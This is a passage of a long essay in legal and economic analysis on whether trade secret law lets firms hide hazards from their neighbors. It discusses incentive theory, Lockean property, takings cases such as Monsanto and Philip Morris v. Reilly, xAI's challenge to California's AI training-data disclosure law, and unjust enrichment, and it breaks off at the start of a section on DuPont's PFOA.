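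Lemley replies that Bone wrongly compares trade secret law with a world in which firms share their information freely. Without the law, Lemley argues, firms would protect their information with walls and armed guards, and even less of it would circulate. This is plausible for processes that a firm can hide inside a factory. How much invention the law adds, and with what drawbacks, is an empirical question. Friedman and colleagues called their analysis tentative and speculative. Besen and Raskind (1991) found much of it useful but were "less sanguine" about the efficiency of intellectual property law and wanted more data.

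Some later data suggest the opposite. Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu (2017), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, studied the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, under which a court can stop someone from taking a job with a competitor on the ground that she could hardly avoid using her old employer's secrets there. They compared inventors affected by the doctrine with other American inventors, and attributed to the doctrine any change that occurred only among the affected inventors. They found that stronger protection for employers reduced innovation.

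Contigiani and colleagues measured innovation by patents, and a laboratory that switches from patenting to secrecy will file fewer patents even if it invents just as much. They thought some of this switching had occurred. Their results also fitted another explanation, that inventors who find it harder to change jobs have less reason to show other employers how good they are. They found no support for the more obvious explanation, that inventors who move less combine fewer ideas. The study is good evidence against assuming that more secrecy always means more invention, but it is not evidence about warning neighbors about hazards. The effects of actual hazard disclosure laws are a better guide to that.

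Compelled disclosure could still be harmful despite these doubts about trade secret law. Risch thinks the law adds little incentive because firms can keep secrets without it, but a firm forced to publish its secrets can't keep them. He expects that requiring firms to release their source code or let competitors tour their factories would discourage invention, especially of things that patents and copyright don't cover. The incentive argument may therefore be a strong objection to forcing firms to publish their know-how, even if it is a weak defense of the trade secret statutes.

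### Rivals and neighbors

That objection depends on what competitors would do with the information. Dickinson argues in *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value* that information can bring in extra profit only if prospective competitors are prevented from using it, and that a firm suing over a trade secret must show that its information has this kind of value. News that Freedom Industries' containment wall was decaying could have forced the company to pay for repairs, but it posed no competitive threat.

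Both kinds of disclosure cost the firm money. If a copier takes its customers, the firm loses part of the reward for something useful it has done, whereas if it has to repair a wall or compensate its neighbors, it is paying a cost it had been leaving to other people. The incentive argument assumes that profit roughly reflects how much an invention is worth to society. That assumption fails for any profit that comes from not paying for the damage.

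Friedman and colleagues note that *L*, the cost to a firm of losing its secret, is not necessarily a loss to society, because rivals may put the information to good use and consumers may benefit. The difference between the firm's loss and society's can be much larger when the information is about a hazard. A factory that loses $1 million in sales after admitting to a leak may have saved its neighbors from $10 million of illness.

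They also suggest that businesses would agree in advance to a limited form of trade secret protection, because every firm that produces information also uses information from others. Each firm would give up the right to steal secrets, keep the right to reverse engineer, and expect to gain on balance. This bargain does not include residents near a plant, who have no formulas to protect and could not have learned about Freedom's wall through reverse engineering.

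In *Kewanee* the Court gave two reasons for thinking that the public loses little from commercial secrecy, and neither applies to hazards. First, it could not see what anyone would gain if companies disclosed customer lists or advertising campaigns, but people who live below a leaking tank have a lot to gain from hearing about the leak. Second, it expected that if one inventor kept a discovery secret, someone else would probably make it soon. That is reasonable when competitors are working on the same problem, but no competitor is inspecting Freedom's tanks, and the people most likely to discover such a hazard independently are those it injures.

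Sharing secrets in confidence doesn't help third parties either. Bone objected that a company cannot teach anyone else a secret it learns under a confidentiality agreement. A licensee that buys a dangerous process may learn about the danger, but the people living next to its plant do not.

The saving on guards does not favor secrecy about hazards over disclosure. A firm that may lawfully hide a hazard will spend less on hiding it than one that fears exposure, but disclosure saves the same money, because nobody pays to guard information that is already public.

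Scholars may have paid little attention to outsiders because of the question they asked. Morten, *Information and Inefficiency*, and related writing criticize past work for judging trade secrecy mainly from the perspective of the companies that produce information. Varadarajan (2014) observes that a law meant to stop competitors from copying now helps companies keep information from consumers and public watchdog groups.

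### A worked example

Suppose a new process would earn a firm $50 million before research costs. It also carries a 5 percent chance of an accident that would cost the neighbors $400 million, an expected loss of $20 million. The neighbors have the right to refuse, and if they knew about the risk they would demand $20 million to accept it. For now, the example leaves out any benefit to buyers or rivals.

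Suppose the research costs $40 million, the project earns $50 million, and the hazard imposes $20 million of expected harm on the neighbors. The firm makes $10 million if it hides the hazard. If it discloses the hazard and pays the neighbors, it loses $10 million, so it does not go ahead. Society is better off without the project, because the research and the expected harm total $60 million, which is more than the project earns. Disclosure has reduced investment in research here, as the incentive argument predicts, but the research was not worth doing.

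If the research costs only $20 million, the project is worth $10 million to society. The firm would make $30 million if it hid the hazard, and $10 million if it disclosed the hazard and paid the neighbors. It would go ahead in either case, so secrecy moves $20 million from the neighbors to the firm without producing any additional invention.

These figures understate the value of disclosure because they assume that neighbors who know about the risk can only ask for money. If a $1 million alarm system would cut the chance of harm from 5 percent to 2 percent, the expected loss would fall from $20 million to $8 million, and the $20 million project would be worth $21 million to society instead of $10 million. Disclosure also gives the firm a reason to invent safer processes. Suppose another $5 million of research would remove the danger. A firm that has to pay the neighbors $20 million will do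 that research, but a firm that can hide the hazard saves $5 million by skipping it.

They also understate the case for secrecy, because inventions usually create benefits that nobody pays for. Suppose buyers of the product gain $15 million beyond what they pay for it. Then even the project with $40 million of research is worth $5 million to society, but the firm will abandon it if it must compensate the neighbors. A defender of secrecy could argue that hiding the hazard gets worthwhile research done.

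Letting firms hide hazards is a bad way to encourage research, because a firm's gain from secrecy depends on how much harm it hides, not on how much buyers benefit. In an example where secrecy is worth $20 million to a firm at a 5 percent risk, it is worth $40 million at a 10 percent risk, even if buyers gain nothing. If the public wants more research than the market provides, taxpayers can subsidize it directly, which would let them choose projects for their benefits and know that they were paying.

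### When a warning gives away the method

Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, a firm can't describe the danger without helping its rivals. A chemist may be able to infer which reaction a factory is running from the name of a solvent, and the factory's output from the quantity in the tank.

If publishing the hazard of the project with $20 million of research also revealed the method, competitors might take $35 million of the firm's earnings. The firm would keep $15 million but owe $20 million for research and $20 million to the neighbors. It would lose $25 million, so public disclosure would stop a project worth $10 million to society, again ignoring buyers and rivals. The incentive argument is most convincing in this case, because the firm would have been willing to pay for all the harm it caused and only the copying deters it.

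Confidential disclosure to a regulator can keep the project profitable. If the regulator keeps the method secret and makes the firm pay the neighbors $20 million, the firm still makes $10 million. The table gives all the results in millions of dollars.

| Research cost | Who learns of the hazard | Firm | Neighbors | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Nobody | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| 40 | Neighbors | 0 (no project) | 0 | 0 |
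| 20 | Nobody | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| 20 | Neighbors | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| 20 | Neighbors, and rivals learn the method | 0 (no project) | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Regulator, who makes the firm pay | +10 | 0 | +10 |

A firm may reply that regulators leak. Some do, and a former inspector may go to work for a competitor. But the firm could still expect a profit from the project unless the chance of a leak exceeded about 29 percent. If a leak would cost the firm $35 million, a 10 percent chance of one reduces the expected profit by $3.5 million, to $6.5 million.

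Firms also routinely take this kind of risk. The Court noted in *Kewanee* that a trade secret remains a secret when its holder reveals it in confidence to employees or licensees. Much of the economic case for trade secret law is that it makes such sharing safe. A company that trusts a contractor in another country with its process needs a special reason not to trust a safety inspector with it. Marshall pointed out in the same case that Congress had explicitly protected trade secrets that firms give to federal agencies.

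The more serious problem is that a regulator may do nothing. If the agency files the report away and never makes the firm pay, the neighbors bear the $20 million risk as if nobody had been told. The agency also won't stop the project with $40 million of research, which should not go ahead at all. Confidential disclosure protects people only if the recipient understands the information and has the power to act on it.

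Secrecy can also deprive the neighbors of precautions that only they can take. The regulator can often prevent this by telling them what to do without explaining the chemistry. If such a public notice cost the firm $5 million in earnings instead of $35 million, the firm could publish it, pay the neighbors and still make $5 million.

### When the hazard information is itself an investment

The incentive argument applies more directly to information a firm has paid to discover about the hazard itself, such as Eastman's toxicity studies. A firm may run fewer tests if each one immediately benefits its rivals, and then nobody will know how dangerous the chemical is.

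In this case, companies have less reason to test because rivals use the data for free. The law could forbid rivals to rely on the studies, or make them pay to do so, and still let toxicologists read the studies.

A firm may also avoid testing because it fears the result. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would save the firm $3 million by showing it how to handle a chemical more safely, but there is a 50 percent chance of a bad result, which would cost the firm $5 million in sales if it had to publish. The test is worth $2 million to the firm if it can keep the result secret, but loses it $500,000 on average if it can't. A duty to disclose would then lead the firm to skip the test, so even the firm wouldn't learn the result. Risch similarly predicts that if rules forced firms to disclose their unwritten business information, they would keep more of it in employees' heads, which is dangerous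 if an engineer becomes afraid to write a memo about a hazard such as a cracked pipe.

This is another reason to combine a duty to disclose with a duty to investigate and keep records. It is a weaker reason to allow secrecy, because a secret test protects the neighbors only if the firm acts on the result. The firm in the example would act, since safer handling saves it money. But if making the chemical safe cost more than the firm stood to lose, the firm could leave the hazard in place.

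Some knowledge of hazards is also know-how. Lemley includes "negative know-how," the knowledge of what does not work, among the things that trade secret law protects. Suppose a firm learns from an explosion that a reaction runs out of control above a certain temperature. Its rivals would pay to know this, and the firm bore the losses from the explosion. But firms don't cause explosions to acquire trade secrets, so letting the firm hide what it learned does little to encourage discovery. A rival that doesn't know may also repeat the accident near other people's homes. The case for some reward is much stronger if the firm spent years deliberately working out the safe conditions for the reaction, though having rivals pay to use the results would again be safer than letting the firm keep them secret.

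### What the argument protects

Under the incentive argument, a firm has good reason to keep competitive know-how from its rivals. This includes the details of a dangerous process, provided that residents couldn't use those details and that someone who can act on them has seen them. The argument gives no reason to hide a danger's existence, size or reach merely because neighbors who knew would demand repairs or compensation.

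A difficult case remains when a warning would reveal the method and no regulator is competent to receive it in confidence. In the example with $20 million of research, complete secrecy leaves society $10 million better off than public disclosure, which would stop the project. If only the total matters, secrecy is preferable, even though the neighbors lose $20 million and never find out. But anyone who thinks the neighbors have a right not to be put at risk will question whether a $10 million gain, all of it to other people, justifies this.

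Even someone who cares only about the total should hesitate to let firms rely on this reasoning. The project with $40 million of research loses society $10 million, but it would look the same as the other project from outside the firm. Only the firm's managers could tell them apart, and they make money by keeping quiet in both cases.

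## If a secret is property, may its owner use it to hide a danger?

The incentive argument justifies protecting a secret only if the public gets something in return, but an owner's right to her property doesn't depend on public benefit. A farmer may keep her land even if the town could make better use of it. If a firm owns its secrets in the same way, neighbors who want to know what is in its tanks are asking for something that belongs to the firm.

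### How labor could make information someone's property

This argument usually starts from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke reasoned that people own themselves and therefore own their labor. Someone who gathers apples from a wild tree has joined her labor to them, so anyone who takes the apples from her also takes her labor. Locke added a condition, which philosophers call the proviso, that "enough, and as good" must be left for others. A man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because the others still have a whole river.

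Information seems to meet this condition more easily than land does. A chemist who works out a new process leaves the facts of chemistry available to everyone else, and trade secret law lets others discover the same process. The philosopher Adam Moore gave a more exact version of the condition in *Intellectual Property and Information Control* (2001), which is that someone may acquire an idea if this leaves nobody else worse off than they were immediately before. Other people did not have the process before the chemist discovered it, so they have no complaint. Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) about a medical researcher who creates a new drug and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher has not deprived anyone of the ingredients, since others can still get them.

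The legal scholar Eric Claeys applies Locke to trade secrets. In *Private Law Theory and Corrective Justice in Trade Secrecy* (2011), he bases the right on productive labor: people who put information to work in a business have a claim that others not interfere by theft or betrayal. He later described a trade secret as a usufruct, which is a right to use something without excluding everyone else from it. This fits the law better than a comparison with owning a house, because the holder of a trade secret has to share it with rivals who discover it independently. Landowners along a river traditionally have a similar right to its water, which lets them draw what they need but not poison it for the people downstream.

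The proviso doesn't stop a firm from owning information about a hazard. Suppose a firm pays an engineer to inspect a containment wall, and she finds it is failing. Her discovery doesn't put the neighbors in any more danger, so the firm passes Moore's test. The inspection also took work, which gives the firm a Lockean claim to the finding. A Lockean who thinks the firm must tell its neighbors needs a reason other than the proviso.

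### Hettinger's doubts

One response is to deny that labor makes anyone the owner of information. In *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989), Edwin Hettinger raised several objections to the claim that it does.

Many people can use the same information at once, so it is not obvious why one of them should be able to shut out the rest. Hettinger thought that anyone who wants to restrict the use of information has to justify doing so. A firm can reply that it loses its lead when a competitor learns its process, but that doesn't justify keeping information from neighbors. If a toxicologist in Charleston had read Eastman's studies in 2013, Eastman would still have had the studies, and it would have kept its lead as long as she did not pass them to a competitor.

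Hettinger also pointed out that inventors build on what other people have done. A chemist who improves a process by 5 percent owes most of the value of the result to earlier chemists. A defender of ownership can answer that the earlier chemists published their work or were paid for it, and that rivals were free to build on it too. This answer is fairly good, but it shows at most that nobody else owns the chemist's share of the result.

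His objection about rewards is harder to answer. Even if hard work deserves a reward, the reward need not be ownership of whatever the work produced. A secret's price depends on demand, luck and how strictly the law punishes copying, none of which measures how hard anyone worked. The inventor might instead deserve a fee, a prize or a limited period of protection. Lynn Paine's reply to Hettinger based the defense of trade secrets on people's freedom to decide whether to reveal their ideas rather than on labor, which makes it closer to an argument from liberty.

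### Confidence before property

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that courts could decide trade secret cases without settling who owned what. In *DuPont v. Masland* (1917), Masland, a former DuPont employee, planned to make artificial leather, and DuPont sued to stop him from using its secret processes. He replied that some of them were well known in the trade, and wanted to show them to expert witnesses who could confirm this. The lower courts had treated the dispute as a conflict between DuPont's property and Masland's right to defend himself.

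Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that calling trade secrets "property" was a loose way of describing some consequences of the law's demand for good faith. Whether or not DuPont had a valuable secret, Masland knew what he knew because the company had trusted him, and so "the property may be denied but the confidence cannot be." The Court barred Masland from showing the processes to experts on his own authority, but let the trial judge decide whether they needed to be seen by anyone else, by whom, and with what precautions. DuPont therefore could not count on complete secrecy when someone had a good reason to know, even in a case against a man who had accepted a confidence.

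If trade secrecy rests on a duty of confidence, a firm has little basis for objecting when its neighbors ask what it stores or repeat what they find out, because they never agreed to keep its secrets. A regulator or a doctor is different, since either may learn a secret by promising to keep it.

However, confidence can't be the whole basis of the law. The photographers who flew over DuPont's unfinished plant half a century later had promised the company nothing, and a court still held that they had acted improperly. Property explains that result more easily, although a general ban on spying would explain it too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a Supreme Court majority declined to read Holmes as a skeptic about ownership, explaining that he had merely found the question irrelevant to the case in front of him.

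### What owning a knife allows

Even if Hettinger is wrong, Holmes was only being cautious, and a firm owns its secrets as fully as anyone owns anything, the firm still needs to show that ownership lets it endanger other people.

Nozick, who defended strong property rights, gave the standard example. Owning a knife allows me to "leave it where I will, but not in your chest." Ownership entitles me to stop you from using the knife and to use it myself in any way that is otherwise permissible, but it does not permit me to stab you. Similarly, a firm that owns a tank may keep trespassers off it but may not empty it into the river. It would be strange if owning a document about the tank gave the firm more freedom to hurt people than owning the tank does.

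Locke's own theory does not let owners use their property to harm others. Before he discusses labor, he says that nobody ought to harm another person "in his life, health, liberty, or possessions." In *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (1993), the legal scholar Wendy Gordon argued that a laborer's property right depends on this duty, since taking the apples that someone has gathered is wrong because it harms her. A right that exists because people must not harm each other can hardly entitle its owner to harm others. Gordon was writing mainly about copyright, and she argued that creators may not use their rights to leave the public worse off than if the work had never existed. By that standard, a company may keep secret a process that nobody else would have had, because the secrecy leaves others no worse off. That defense fails if the company uses the process to contaminate a well that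 was clean before it arrived.

This reading is awkward for Lockeans because it would seem to forbid ordinary competition, which also leaves people worse off, as when a baker loses her customers to a better baker. Lockeans do not want to forbid competition, so they have to distinguish losses that infringe someone's rights from losses that do not. The distinction is difficult in some cases, but poisoning a person clearly infringes their rights.

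### Silence, and running a plant in silence

A firm might say that the knife is a bad comparison because keeping a report in a filing cabinet injures nobody. On this view, if anyone in Charleston became ill, the cause was the chemical that leaked from a tank, not the information missing from a data sheet. A duty not to harm others requires people to refrain from certain acts, and a firm that keeps quiet is not acting.

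This is a good defense for someone who is only silent. Suppose a hiker notices that a bridge on a public trail is rotten and doesn't tell anybody. She may be callous, but she hasn't put the next hiker in danger. But Freedom Industries was also storing chemicals behind a broken wall, upstream of a city's water intake.

A man who drives at night without headlights can't excuse himself by saying that he merely failed to switch them on, because the complaint is that he is driving in the dark. He can meet it by turning on the lights or by parking the car, and nobody is entitled to insist on the first. Similarly, a firm whose secret hides a danger may warn the people at risk, remove the danger, or close the plant and keep its secret. But it may not go on imposing a serious risk on people who don't know about it. The duty to inform is therefore a condition of carrying on the dangerous activity,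 and the firm still owns its information.

Closing the plant does not always end the danger. If a solvent has already reached the groundwater, the firm can no longer keep people safe by shutting down instead of warning them. Even after it closes, it has to warn them because it created the danger, just as someone who digs a pit across a path has to put up a sign before going home.

The argument is weaker when the firm did not create the danger. Suppose a mining company drills test holes, finds natural arsenic in the groundwater under a village, and decides not to mine there. The company has harmed nobody, so the duty not to harm does not require it to tell the villagers. A strict libertarian would conclude that it may say nothing, or offer to sell them the result. Locke would probably have disagreed. In his *First Treatise* he held that charity gives a person in extreme want a title to some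 of what another has in plenty. Arsenic results suit this sort of charity unusually well, because the company can give them away and still have them. It could also report the arsenic and leave out what the drilling revealed about ore, which is what a competitor would want. But this is a duty to help, and people who accept a duty not to harm often reject it or think it much weaker.

Another objection is that forcing a firm to publish a secret gives its property to other people. The law can forbid me to stab you without giving you my knife. A defender of property can therefore accept that the firm must stop endangering its neighbors and still say that the state should pay the firm if it forces disclosure. American courts have dealt with this version of the argument for a century.

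### When does the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and courts apply the same rule to the states. The clause obviously covers a farm that the government seizes for a road, but it is less clear whether it covers a secret that the government publishes.

In an early case, *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), the Supreme Court said that a manufacturer's right to keep its compounds and processes secret is subject to the state's police power, its general power to protect the public. The company sold a table syrup named "Mary Jane," which was 85 percent corn syrup, 10 percent molasses and 5 percent sorghum. It challenged Kansas's labeling rules for such mixtures and lost. The Court wrote that it was "too plain for argument" that no manufacturer has a constitutional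 right to sell goods without giving the buyer fair information about them.

The decision was about honest labels for buyers, so it does not settle what a firm must tell its neighbors. But a shopper who distrusts Mary Jane can choose not to buy it. If a seller has to inform even shoppers, it is hard to see why it would have a stronger right to withhold information from people who can't refuse the risk.

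In 1984 the Court heard a case directly about health and safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on studies that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides. In 1978 Congress had amended the federal pesticide law to let the agency use one company's studies when considering another company's application, and to let it release health, safety and environmental data to the public. Monsanto argued that both changes took its property.

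The Court agreed that the data were property, so far as Missouri law treated them as trade secrets. It observed that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that a bankrupt firm's secrets pass to its trustee. It also cited Locke's chapter on property. But not every disclosure was a taking. That depended mainly on whether Monsanto could reasonably expect, when it handed over the data, that the agency would keep them secret.

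Disclosure could be a taking only for data that Monsanto submitted between October 22, 1972, and September 30, 1978. During that period, a company could mark its data as trade secrets, and the law forbade the agency to publish any that qualified. Before then, the pesticide law did not say what the agency could do with health and safety data, and the Supreme Court thought that a company in such a closely watched industry should have foreseen that the government might publish them. After that period, every applicant knew from the 1978 amendments that the agency might release its studies, and could decide whether a license to sell was worth it. Even where disclosure was a taking, Monsanto could not stop it. The Supreme Court threw out a lower court's order barring the agency from using the new provisions, because a company whose property has been taken for a public purpose can sue for compensation.

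So although the Court called the data property, Monsanto's possible claim depended on the government's promise to keep the data confidential. This is close to where Holmes had started.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. Before 1972 the agencies had not released such studies, and a general criminal statute punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authority. She found it hard to imagine how a company could not have expected secrecy. Her objection is persuasive, and it exposes an odd consequence of the Court's approach. If property lasts only as long as the owner can reasonably expect to keep it, a legislature can eliminate it by announcing its plans in advance. The Court resisted part of this conclusion by rejecting the EPA's argument that federal law had displaced Monsanto's rights, since that would have left the Takings Clause with nothing to protect.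 Advance notice also leaves a company with a choice, because Monsanto could keep a study secret by not selling that pesticide in the United States.

### Losing a lead and losing customers

The most important passage for hidden hazards is a footnote in which the Court wrote that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors. If a disclosure helps a rival improve its own product or get it approved, that may be a taking. But if a disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the lost profit "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret," because the loss comes from buyers learning what the product is worth to them.

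Suppose publishing a study costs a pesticide maker $12 million. Farmers learn that the product damages their crops and stop buying it, which costs the firm $9 million. A competitor uses the data to improve its own product and takes $3 million in sales from the firm. The firm has a claim to the $3 million at most. If the study had contained nothing useful to the competitor, the firm would have no claim, however much it lost.

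The footnote is about customers, and the Court did not say what would happen if neighbors learned about a hazard and demanded repairs, but the same reasoning seems to apply. A firm that must rebuild a wall loses no advantage over its competitors, except perhaps the money it saved by spending less on the wall. It cannot own savings that came from endangering people unless it had a right to endanger them, which the property argument was supposed to prove.

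The lower court had seen no point in publishing the studies because it thought a pesticide's label and the EPA's approval gave the public enough assurance. The Supreme Court left that judgment to Congress, but added that public disclosure is a check on the agency's decisions and helps people work out risks specific to how they use a product. Denison made much the same point after the Elk River spill.

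### How the pesticide law paid for safety data

The 1978 amendments also show that a firm can be paid for its research without hiding the results, because they distinguished reading a study from relying on it to get a product approved.

For ten years after a company registered a new active ingredient, the agency could not use its data to support anyone else's application without the company's permission. For 15 years after submission, later applicants could rely on other data submitted after 1969 only if they offered to pay the company that had produced them. If the two could not agree on terms within 90 days, either could demand binding arbitration. The agency could approve the later applicant's product while payment was still in dispute. If the company that had produced the data refused to take part in the negotiations or arbitration, it lost its right to payment. Once the periods had run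 out, anyone could rely on the data without paying.

The public could ask to see the results and methods of safety tests. A competitor who read them gained little in the American market, because the payment rules still applied to any application that used them. The law barred disclosure of manufacturing processes and the identities of deliberately added inert ingredients, such as the chemicals that dissolve or dilute the active one, unless the head of the agency found disclosure necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

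A company might still worry about sales abroad, where a rival could submit the published studies to a regulator that required no payment. Congress anticipated this and barred the agency from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent, though somebody could presumably pass the studies on anyway. The amendments also offered no payment for public disclosure itself and did not tell the arbitrators how to set a price. Monsanto challenged the arbitration, but the Court thought it was too early to decide because no arbitrator had yet made an award involving Monsanto's data.

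A scheme like this would have addressed Eastman's worry about competitors using its studies for free. It also rewards the work without relying on secrecy, as Hettinger asked. But it suits an industry in which competitors need a license and a regulator can see whose data they are using. A similar scheme for manufacturing processes would be much harder to enforce, because a rival that learns one may use it undetected in its own factory for years.

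### The cigarette recipes

The tobacco companies did better than Monsanto. As Judge Torruella explained in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002), a Massachusetts law required manufacturers to give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand of cigarettes, snuff and chewing tobacco, in order of relative amount. The state could publish a list whenever doing so "could reduce risks to public health." The companies treated the lists as trade secrets and disclosed them by brand only with some guarantee of confidentiality, if at all. The district court ruled for the companies, a divided panel of the appeals court ruled for the state, and the full appeals court then reheard the case.

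The tobacco companies won. According to the summary in Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*, the court accepted that protecting public health might be a compelling purpose but found the law not well enough tailored to it. It found that the health benefits were speculative and that the companies' loss would be enormous. The court distinguished the pesticide case because Monsanto had received something valuable in exchange for its data, whereas Massachusetts offered the tobacco companies no substantial benefit. The court concluded that the state could not make them give up their secrets as a condition of selling a legal product.

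This last point is hard to reconcile with the syrup case, in which the company got nothing from Kansas except permission to go on selling syrup. It also makes a company's duty to disclose depend on whether the state runs a licensing scheme, even though a chemical is just as dangerous to the people downstream when its owner needs no license to store it.

The court's other reason is better. A list of everything in a cigarette, in order of quantity, is a large part of the recipe, and "could reduce risks" is a loose standard for making it public. Smokers and the people who breathe their smoke secondhand mostly need to know what the smoke does to them. The state could have asked for measurements of the toxic substances in the smoke, named only the additives that its scientists thought dangerous, or studied the full lists in confidence. The decision is therefore a warning against demanding more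 than the danger requires, but it would be much less help to a company that refused to name a poison.

### xAI and the training data law

The same constitutional argument now arises over artificial intelligence. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022.

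Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025. It called the statute a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," as reported in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. It also claimed that the statute was too vague and violated the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak.

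On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But xAI had described the industry in general terms and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, much larger than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way. A court can't decide whether the state has taken a secret until it knows roughly what the secret is. xAI came closer with its free speech claim. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would win on it, but that was not enough for an injunction.

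xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, and the duty to disclose remained in force, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even a ruling in its favor need not settle whether the law takes its property.

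Monsanto's case strengthens one of xAI's arguments. The law covers systems released as far back as 2022, more than two years before California enacted it, so xAI can say that it had no warning when it assembled some of its data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this could help a takings claim. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries, and that OpenAI's is especially general. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything of value.

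The loss that xAI fears at least fits a takings claim. It told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, which would make the company lose its lead whether or not Grok is dangerous. For the same reason, the case has little bearing on hidden hazards. AB 2013 concerns what went into a product, and California defends it mainly as a way for people to compare AI systems and judge their likely biases and limitations. A company could win the right to keep its list of sources secret and still have no right to hide a test in which its model helped someone make a weapon.

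Training data can affect how dangerous a model is, though. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done this unless the company discloses something about its data. That is a reason to require a company to say whether it removed such material, and perhaps to let an auditor check in confidence, but it is a weak reason to make the company tell its competitors where it got the rest of its data.

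## Who is unjustly enriched when a hazard is kept secret?

A firm that can't show it owns a secret may still object that a rival who profits from it is unjustly enriched. The firm paid for the research and the rival gets the benefit, which seems unfair whoever owns the information. This argument is a weak objection to a neighbor learning about a hazard, and it may count against a firm that hides one.

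### Reaping without sowing

The best-known version comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). The two agencies supplied competing newspapers. During the First World War, foreign governments barred International News Service (INS) from gathering news in their countries or using their telegraph lines. INS copied Associated Press (AP) stories from bulletin boards and early editions in eastern cities, then telegraphed them to its customers farther west, who could sometimes print them before AP's members did. The Court upheld an order against this, reasoning that INS was "endeavoring to reap where it has not sown."

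The stories were already public, so the case was about copying rather than secrecy. The majority treated news as "quasi property" only between the two competitors, whatever rights either had against the public. Anyone who bought a newspaper could tell other people what was in it for free, provided this didn't unreasonably interfere with AP's business of selling news.

The law of restitution has a more exact test. A person must give back a benefit if she received it at someone else's expense and has no just ground for keeping it. If a bank pays $1,000 into the wrong account, for example, the account holder must return it even though she did nothing wrong. INS clearly received a benefit, since it got foreign news for the price of a telegram, and AP's members lost the advantage of being first. It is harder to say whether INS lacked a just ground.

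### Is it wrong to profit from other people's work?

People often gain from work they haven't paid for. A café next to a theater sells more coffee when the theater has a hit, and owes the theater nothing. Justice Louis Brandeis pointed out in his dissent that a business that follows a pioneer into a new market profits largely from the pioneer's labor and expense, and that the law encourages this. He also wrote that the "argument is not advanced by characterizing such taking and use a misappropriation."

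Appeals to commercial morality, which the Court also made in *Kewanee*, can be circular in the same way. If commercial morality means what firms do, any copying becomes acceptable once enough firms do it. If it means what firms ought to do, we still need a reason why they ought not to copy. Bone recommends leaving most protection to contract, which would avoid the problem because a firm could then generally complain only about people who had made it a promise.

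Gordon's *On Owning Information* (1992) describes how American judges came to favor the argument anyway. For long periods they had accepted free riding as a way of serving public demand. From about 1970, many began to assume that whoever produces something valuable should own the reward, a tendency Gordon calls the restitutionary impulse. She proposes a narrower wrong, "malcompetitive copying," and criticizes courts for dropping sensible limits on lawsuits against free riders, such as the requirement that the two sides be competitors, which an Illinois decision rejected in 1983.

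A defender of trade secrets can answer that a thief does more than free ride. AP had also accused INS of bribing newspaper employees to pass on stories before publication. The lower courts had forbidden this, and nobody defended it before the Supreme Court. Brandeis accepted that fraud, force or a breach of trust would make competition unfair. Bribery is wrong for reasons unrelated to unearned profit, so a rival who gets a formula that way has no just ground for keeping what he makes from it, and the reasoning isn't circular. Holmes found the independent wrong in deception, because INS had passed the stories off as its own. He would have let INS keep using them if it credited AP.

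The majority also replied that nobody could afford to gather news if everyone could copy it at once. This may be true, but it is the incentive argument again. Unjust enrichment adds the principle that people should not keep the profits of a wrong, which applies only once someone has identified the wrong.

### A resident who finds out

Suppose that in 1985 a woman near Parkersburg, West Virginia, had learned that her tap water contained a chemical from the nearby DuPont plant, and had started buying bottled water. She would have gained some safety, but DuPont would have lost no customers to her, because she would not have been selling Teflon. If her neighbors had also found out, the company might have had to pay for water filters, but that would have been the cost of dealing with its own pollution. The woman would also have had a just ground for her gain, because she was entitled not to drink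 the chemical.

It makes no difference that DuPont paid to test the water, because a company that endangers people can't charge them for the cost of warning them, even if it created the danger by accident.

A newspaper that ran the story would have made money from DuPont's tests, which brings it closer to INS. But it would have been selling news, not chemicals, so it would not have taken the reward DuPont was working for. Gordon's concern about competition matters here because, without that limit, a company could claim a share of the profits of anyone who reported on its dangers.

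### What DuPont knew about PFOA

The chemical in the water was PFOA, also called C8, which DuPont used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant from 1951. It doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew.

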